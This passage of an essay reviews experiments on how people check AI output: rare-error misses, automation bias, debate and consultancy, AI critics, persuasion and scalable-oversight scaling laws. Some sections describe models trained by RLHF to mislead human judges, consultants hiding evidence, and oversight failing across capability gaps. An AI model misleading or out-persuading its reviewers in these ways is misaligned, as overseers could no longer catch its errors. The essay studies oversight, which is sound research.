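Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans and colleagues inserted mammograms of known cancers into a hospital's ordinary workload, and reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 30% of them. Radiologists who read the same images in a session where half showed cancer missed 12%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate of cancer in ordinary North American screening at three or four per 1,000 women. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport security officers and drivers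 watching for road hazards among the other people affected by rarity.

Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as AI systems improve and errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer behaves like Wolfe's participants, and the share of wrong outputs among 10,000 falls from 50% to 1%. Wrong outputs fall from 5,000 to 100, a factor of 50, but those the reviewer misses fall only from 350 to 30, a factor of about 12. The better system still does less harm, but the reviewer now catches 70% of the errors instead of 93%, and reads about 143 outputs for each error caught instead of about two. A company that measured its reviewers' skill on a sample with many planted errors would overestimate how many they catch in ordinary work.

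Part of the effect is a sensible response to rarity. According to *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, people quickly answer "absent" when targets are rare, and current theory holds that they also demand stronger evidence before answering "present". They then find only the most visible or typical targets, so an unusual AI error would be especially easy to miss.

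Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, shows how far an ideal checker would go. Suppose the evidence in an image has an average strength of 0 without a target and d with one, and varies around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a share p of images contain a target, a checker who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should answer "present" when the evidence is stronger than

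d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − p)/p].

With d = 3, this checker misses 7% of targets when half the images contain one, the same share Wolfe's participants missed. It misses 22% when one image in ten contains a target and 51% when one in a hundred does, compared with 16% and 30% for the participants. So a higher miss rate when targets are rare need not be a defect of the human mind.

The ideal checker in this calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, (1 − p)/p becomes (1 − p)/(kp). When one image in a hundred has a target, k = 99 returns the threshold to its value when half the images had one. Among 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, the checker would then catch 93 of the wrong ones but raise about 660 false alarms.

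Incentives help people to a limited extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards than when all earned the same. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

Inattention seems to be another reason people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and measured how often their minds wandered. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare targets. If they are right, shorter sessions might help reviewers without any change in their standard of evidence.

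*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tested, including having two people search together, forcing people to answer more slowly and adding more common targets. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. It interrupted long stretches without feedback with shorter bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they had been right. An employer could copy this by occasionally giving reviewers a batch of outputs with many planted faults and immediately telling them which they had missed.

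Searching in pairs failed, which suggests that a second reader may help less than expected. Two people who both expect to find nothing may give up at the same point, in which case their misses aren't independent. A simpler remedy is to let people correct their previous answer. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that this removed most of the effect, which suggests that many people had pressed "absent" out of habit and noticed at once. But Wolfe and colleagues later found that it did not remove the effect in harder images resembling X-rays of luggage.

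### Following a machine's advice

In the experiments on rare targets, people search alone, but an overseer often starts from an AI system's answer. Automation bias can then lead the overseer to make errors they would not have made without that answer.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds per round to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right in some rounds and wrong in others.

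The estimated probability that people switched their answers after advice from the AI rose with familiarity with AI, from 19% among the least familiar to a peak of 29%, then fell to 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge of AI overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

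However, switching is not always a mistake. During practice, with no time limit and the whole aircraft in view, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. A person who is guessing can reasonably defer to an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when people take advice than of when they take too much of it.

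Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the others. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

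This might mean that training removes about half of the error, but nobody assigned the training at random. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against 52% for the other students, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the others. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but cadets may differ from other students in ways unrelated to their training.

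The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in about 45% of rounds by Kahn and colleagues' count. That figure is probably too high, because they counted everyone who did not switch as rejecting the advice, and the total number of rounds suggests that this included people who already agreed with it. The design also could not test errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. An AI reviewer that reports no faults can lead to this kind of error.

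### Physicians and faulty advice

Medical experiments test people who know their subject. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

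The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so some of the gap could come from good advice helping rather than bad advice doing harm. A study of 223 health professionals measured the harm separately. Wrong AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without help, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.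 Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

Participants could choose whether to look at the AI's recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. Everyone had the training, so the trial can't measure how much error the training prevented, but a good deal remained. The AI's errors were also common in the trial, and the work on rare targets suggests that physicians might miss a larger share of them if they appeared only once in a hundred cases.

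The results of a trial in ordinary clinics are less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that physicians who had help from a chatbot wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not, which suggests that the physicians with help weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers had not planted errors in the chatbot's advice, so the trial did not measure how many errors the physicians would have caught.

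### Remedies for automation bias

Some designers hope that people will catch more errors if the AI explains its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some received no help. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help.

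Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their other results barely support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 30.6% if they saw the short answer. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not, so some of the radiologists' improvement may have come from better advice. The list of five diagnoses was worse than no explanation. Radiologists followed its first suggestion 80% of the time when both it and its explanation were wrong, perhaps because a list looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives.

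*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that less experienced physicians made better diagnoses with a model's suggestions. Biased suggestions removed much of that benefit, and further explanation did not restore it.

A direct warning about a particular answer seems to work better. In a second randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

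This would recover about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial. The comparison is rough because the trials used different models and participants, and the second had no group that received error-free advice. The traffic light may also work less well in practice. Three other models can probably detect an error that a researcher has written into a recommendation, but they may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

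Overseers can also commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Everyone in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment did so, so it cannot show whether this helps. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested it in "Who Goes First?" (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. Answering first is still useful if accepting bad advice does much more damage than rejecting good advice.

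In *The Supervision Paradox*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Naito (2026) argues that human capacity to check work has a biological ceiling that neither training nor tools can substantially change, because people still have to verify the tools. He concludes that the only solution is to slow AI output to the rate at which people can check it. In support, he cites a review of 35 studies that, he says, found explanations and feedback about trust ineffective against automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite what appears to be the same review for the more hopeful point that the best designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

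Unaided attention does have a ceiling, but people don't have to verify a tool again each time they use it. Someone who has checked a spreadsheet formula for a five-way interaction can apply it to a thousand data sets. Naito limits his argument to work where no formal or mechanical check is possible, and his case is stronger there, as in judging whether a physician's diagnosis is right.

### Experts with more time

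Most of these experiments test quick decisions. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had seconds to look at each aircraft, and the physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized trials of language models in diagnosis use fixed written cases or structured tasks, so physicians cannot question a patient as they would in a real consultation.

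An expert who has three weeks to check one result can rest, write out the intermediate steps, and work out her own answer before reading the AI's. She can also look for new evidence, such as another test or a second data set. But more time would not necessarily protect her from automation bias, since she might spend it looking for reasons to believe the AI's answer. To test whether more time helps, researchers would have to give experts faulty results and weeks to examine them, which is much more expensive than a laboratory study that shows people pictures of aircraft.

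## Experiments in which people judge the work of AI

Researchers who study AI oversight have asked people to judge longer and harder material than pictures of aircraft, such as answers about stories they have not read, programs that may contain faults, and debates between AI systems. Most of these experiments are meant to find methods of scalable oversight, which would let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a model's code whether it will run. The experiments also help show why people make errors, because they vary the judge's time, knowledge, access to evidence or help from AI.

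### Non-experts as judges

To find out whether a method of oversight works, researchers have to know the right answers. If a question is too hard for everyone, nobody can tell whether the judge got it right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a design called sandwiching that avoids this problem. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes its three roles:

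- A non-expert supervises the model but can neither do the task nor judge the result unaided.
- The model has the ability to do the task but may not do it as the non-expert wants.
- An expert can judge the result reliably, which provides the answer key.

Suppose a layperson can correctly judge 50% of a model's medical answers, and a doctor can judge 90%. If the layperson reaches 70% with a new method of oversight, the method has closed half of the gap:

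(70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 1/2.

Researchers can use this design to learn a lot about how training, time and information affect people's judgments, but little about the limits of the human mind. Experts are human, so if they avoid an error, some combination of those things can remove it. To find a cognitive limit, researchers would need errors that experts also make, and another way to know the right answer.

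### Time to check

Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports that on QuALITY's hard questions, people with no time limit were right 89% of the time, while people with 45 seconds to search the passage were right less than half the time. Time clearly matters, but this comparison exaggerates its effect because questions were classed as hard when people with 45 seconds mostly got them wrong.

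*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test that directly varied the effort spent on checking, with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the checker. The model received financial briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and it could look up lines in the companies' accounts one at a time. At each level of effort, 25 of the briefs contained errors. The model caught none of these with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Nine lookups are enough to see the revenue, net income and operating income of all three companies.

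The first lookup added 32 percentage points, the next two added 8 each, and the last six added nearly 9 each, so the gain per lookup did not fall further after the initial drop. The checker's ability was the same throughout, so its misses came from seeing too little of the accounts. The test could not show whether a person doing the same job would get bored and skip some lookups.

### Access to the source

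In the best-known experiments on debate, the judge cannot read a text that the debaters have read. Michael and colleagues had two people argue for different answers to a question about a story from the QuALITY dataset. The judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Other judges questioned a single adviser, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultation.

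Judges depended on other people's quotations in both conditions, so the 10-point difference is good evidence that an opponent helps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in the consultations arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can quote the passage that a consultant leaves out. The judges' skill also mattered. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged, which suggests that better training or selection could remove some of the other judges' errors.

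Debate's advantage over consultation disappeared when AI systems replaced people as debaters and consultants. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultations. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as much as people did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations. They were also worse at answering their opponents' arguments.

AI debaters soon improved. In an experiment by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges answered questions about a story correctly 88% of the time after reading AI debates, compared with 60% for judges who had neither the story nor a debate. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review that cites these figures, concludes that debate favours the truth. But the debates also gave judges quotations from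 the story, so the 28-point gain does not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of seeing parts of the text. Judges who could read the story themselves might have gained as much.

Later results suggest that a large part of debate's benefit came from the debaters' access to hidden information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues replaced the human judges with weaker models and tested a wider range of tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the debaters in that study had no hidden information, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question directly. It also cites a 2026 study in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at classifying the answers.

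*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single consultant. But the consultant in these experiments is wrong half the time, which can induce automation bias in the judges, as Recchia and colleagues (2025) observe in *Confirmation bias*. A model that people use at work is usually right more often than that, so trusting it does less harm on average, but its users also have less reason to be suspicious when it is wrong.

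### Knowledge and prior beliefs

Carro and her colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). Roughly equal numbers of the 507 participants held true and false general beliefs about these subjects. For example, someone who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed was likely to misjudge a claim about American policy towards them.

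Participants in the main condition chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group's percentages correspond to 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. The debate may therefore have made people abandon false beliefs without showing them which statement was true. The consultancy group started 10 percentage points higher, so it had fewer mistakes to correct, and the difference between the two groups' final scores is small enough to be due to chance.

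When Carro and colleagues formed groups of judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Individual judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, so an overseer could send the less confident judgements for another check.

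The paper's title contrasts people with weaker AI models, but the two started from different levels of accuracy. Without any beliefs imposed on them, leading companies' models were right at least 84% of the time before the debate, so they had much less room to improve than people did. One of them, GPT-5.2, improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about a narrower use of model judges, in which they score a stronger model's answers for use in training.

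Debate also helped people with strong opinions. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consulting a single AI adviser. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% with debate.

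In both experiments, new arguments corrected some errors, which shows that those errors came from what people knew or believed beforehand. The experiments do not show why other errors remained. People might have held on to their beliefs against good evidence, which could be a limit of cognition, or a few hundred words might not have given them enough information. Neither experiment compared debate with letting people research the question themselves.

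### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in another system's work and describes them to a person. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critics, including a specially trained model called CriticGPT, on programs to which people had deliberately added faults. The critics caught many more of these faults than the contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI.

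The contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, so a shortage of time does not explain well why they missed what they did. McAleese and colleagues noticed that some contractors lacked knowledge of the subject a program dealt with, and that contractors without AI help made fewer comments. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes. It also provides little evidence about the best human reviewers, because OpenAI had not selected the contractors for being the best.

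AI critics have since been tested on scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. An omission is hard to spot because the reader has to know what should have been there. Litvak did not count how often the systems criticized passages that were sound.

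AI reviewers also make the same criticisms as one another more often than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms in reviews of published papers. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. This is consistent with Litvak's result, since AI reviewers that share a fifth of their criticisms can still add a lot to one another. But if a journal already has several AI reviewers, a person is more likely than another AI to raise something new.

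### Evidence or verdicts

An AI critic that catches errors is useful only if the overseer uses its report well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that people working with CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone, and investigates which kinds of help let people improve on what the AI achieves by itself.

In one experiment, participants checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right about 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

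Jain and colleagues then gave different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output. Only showing people the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people in this group were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

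Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. All these groups had the same fact-checker and similar sentences, so the comparison isolates the effect of the AI's opinion. It also suggests that showing people only the evidence could remedy automation bias, since they would have no verdict to resist. People and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy when people were shown only the evidence.

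The benefit didn't last. When participants from the same pool returned, those without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, measured per person. The evidence no longer made participants significantly more accurate on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. Many of the original errors therefore probably came from inexperience and went away with practice. However, the people who chose to return may have been better fact-checkers to begin with.

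*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistance with more than 420 people without special expertise, on 1,886 questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception by AI systems. On the questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. People gained mostly by accepting good suggestions and seldom by catching bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's answer was right, but only by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

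Xu and colleagues also had the AI divide each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY but did not improve it on the questions about deception. For one conversation about gardening, the AI produced smaller questions about the advice instead of asking whether the adviser was behaving suspiciously. Methods such as debate also divide hard questions into easier ones, and this result shows how the division can hide the problem. More careful instructions to the AI might fix this failure, so it is a limit of tools.

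*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from legal work, in which people checked whether court cases met a list of requirements. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. People working alone were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement, but people with its help were more accurate than the assistant alone on most of them. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but relied on some. The requirements told reviewers what to look for, which may be why they could add more than Xu's participants did.

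### Answers trained to win approval

A model that learns from people's ratings might learn to give answers that only look right. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people, or a program trained to imitate their ratings, approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurately people judged models' answers before and after the models received this training.

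In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question, and could see the passage and the model's argument for one answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. People with no time limit had already established the right answers to the reading questions and written a set of tests for each programming problem.

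RLHF raised people's approval rate for the programs by 14.3 percentage points but hardly made the programs more correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 29.6% of its programs before training and 47.9% after. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one scoring method and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

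The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all of the three to five tests a judge had written. Carelessness does not explain the extra errors, because people spent slightly longer on these programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. In the reading task, the trained model was better at inventing evidence that people found convincing and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

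The judges' time and tools stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of changing the model. It does not show which weakness in the judges let the errors through. Better tools would have been enough for the programs, because Wen and colleagues counted a program as wrong only if it failed at least one of the problem's tests (34 on average), and a judge with the full set would have caught every wrong program. More time would probably have helped with the reading questions, since the answer key came from people who had as much time as they wanted.

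The claim about RLHF is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code. They argue that these bugs made the training unrealistic and encouraged the model to exploit its scoring. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original conclusion. They still accept that optimizing a model for human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people. The original study remains useful evidence that people with a few minutes can be much worse at judging some wrong answers than others, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces the more convincing wrong answers.

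### Persuasion

An AI system that is good at changing people's minds might also talk an overseer into approving bad work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest comparison so far between AI and expert human persuaders, and covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. After talking to an AI, they gave nearly 15 pence more on average than after talking to a professional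 fundraiser.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

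Policy proposals have no answer key, so a change in someone's rating is not an error. People could barely tell whether the claims they heard were accurate, which matters more for verification. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation and people's sense that their partner had made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of inaccurate claims was just as strongly associated with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

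This limit may come from the circumstances. If looking up a claim takes a minute, the conversation was far too short to check 37 claims but long enough to check 12. However, nobody had asked the participants to check facts, and the experiment didn't test whether they would have caught more falsehoods if they had tried. Slowing the AI down removed its advantage over human experts, but the experts were persuasive too.

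Persuasiveness seems to affect judgement differently when someone argues the other side. Khan and colleagues made AI debaters and AI consultants, which argue unopposed, more persuasive by choosing their best arguments from several drafts. The judges, which were other models, became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a consultant was. This is probably because the debater with the right answer has better evidence to use and so gains more from the improvement. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer has no opponent to point out what it leaves out.

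It is still uncertain whether the truth has this advantage in general. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs, which supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions were subjective, so those positions were not necessarily true. In Carro's panels of three identical AI judges, a judge that was alone in being right switched to the others' answer 25.8% of the time, while one that was alone in being wrong switched 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges switched more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

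When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after conversations about policy, the persuasive effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline does little to help an overseer who has to decide at the end of the conversation, when the effect is strongest.

### The capability gap

People can improve on a model's answers if they have knowledge that it lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that seemed to show the benefits of a simple method of oversight. They concluded that the participants had probably answered the questions they knew the answers to and deferred to the model on the rest.

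Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions for certain and accepts the model's answers to the rest. If the model is right with probability a whether or not the person knows the answer, the person's accuracy is k + (1 − k)a, which is k(1 − a) higher than the model's. When k is 40%, the person adds 12 percentage points if the model is right 70% of the time, but only 0.4 points if it is right 99% of the time. The person corrects 40% of the model's errors in both cases because the errors are assumed to be spread evenly. If a better model makes mistakes only on questions that the person cannot answer, the person corrects none of them. Recchia and colleagues therefore say that this strategy does not provide meaningful oversight as models improve. In two new experiments, they found no overall advantage for the simple methods they tried.

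In two experiments, combining people's judgments with the AI's added less accuracy when the AI had a larger lead. In Jain's experiment, the AI was 7 points more accurate than the people's majority vote, and combining the two without further help added 1.6 points to the AI's score. In Xu's experiment, the AI was 19 points ahead and the combination added 0.4 points, too little for an experiment of that size to distinguish from zero. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify those questions. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

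Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of a capability gap more systematically, but with AI models as the overseers. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent expects to score about one point in eleven. They estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, using a chain in which each model that has passed its check then oversees a stronger one. The success rates were:

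- 51.7% for debate
- 13.5% for Mafia, a party game about identifying hidden enemies
- 10.0% for finding a deliberately planted weakness in code
- 9.4% for a game called Wargames

All four rates fell further when the systems under oversight were stronger. The same gap in ability produced very different results in different games, so the kind of task and the method of oversight also matter. The overseers were models, so the results don't measure how steeply human performance would fall, but they show that an overseer without specifically human weaknesses can still fail because it is weaker than the system it oversees.

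| Study | Condition changed | Effect | Inference about the source of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Counting the Bandages* | Number of lookups, with an AI checker | Errors caught rose from 0% to 100% | Seeing too little evidence |
| Michael and colleagues | An opponent for the adviser | 84% right, against 74% | One-sided access to evidence; judges' skill also mattered |
| Khan and colleagues | AI debate about a hidden story | 88% right, against 60% | Lack of access, mixed with the effect of argument |
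| Carro and colleagues | AI debate on unfamiliar subjects | Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% | Mistaken prior beliefs; the cause of the remaining errors is unknown |
| McAleese and colleagues | AI critics in place of human reviewers | Critics caught many more planted faults | Lack of knowledge or thoroughness, and probably not of time |
| Jain and colleagues | Evidence shown with or without the AI's verdict | Evidence alone helped; adding reasoning and a verdict did harm when the AI was wrong | The form of the tool, and automation bias |
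| Jain and colleagues | Practice | Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% | Probably inexperience |
| Wen and colleagues | The model's training | Wrong programs accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9% | Too few tests; the claim about RLHF is disputed |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI's speed and length of reply | The advantage over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero | Volume of information; ability to check claims not tested |
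| Engels and colleagues | Capability gap, with AI overseers | Success of 9.4% to 51.7% at a gap of 400 points | Relative ability and type of task; no direct evidence about people |

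## Cases from mathematics: correct results that few people can follow

Experiments on AI oversight usually depend on experts who already know the right answer. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can also confirm a proof that no expert has understood, so mathematicians can know that a result is correct long before they can explain it. AI systems produced several results of this kind in 2026, but mathematicians had been arguing about similar cases since the 1970s.

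### Proofs too long to survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and a computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking them. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey this proof, meaning read it from start to finish and see that every step follows. Anyone who accepts the theorem has to trust that the computer worked properly, much as scientists trust a well-run experiment. Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem, but he thought accepting it on these grounds changed what mathematicians mean by a proof.

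Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that people survey a proof to check it, but that a proof doesn't have to be surveyable to be a proof. If so, a different way of checking could be just as good, and the history of the four-color theorem suggests it could be better. Alfred Kempe published a short proof in 1879 that any mathematician could read, and 11 years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake in it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the computer proof in which the proof checker Coq confirmed every step, including the calculations.

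The Kepler conjecture is that no way of stacking equal balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it, and that they had run out of energy. Hales then led a large team that in 2014 finished a formal proof, which a computer program can check step by step. The referees had the right training and could have followed any single step, so they were limited by circumstances rather than ability. The proof checker removed that limit, although preparing the proof for it took more than ten years.

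### The unit distance conjecture

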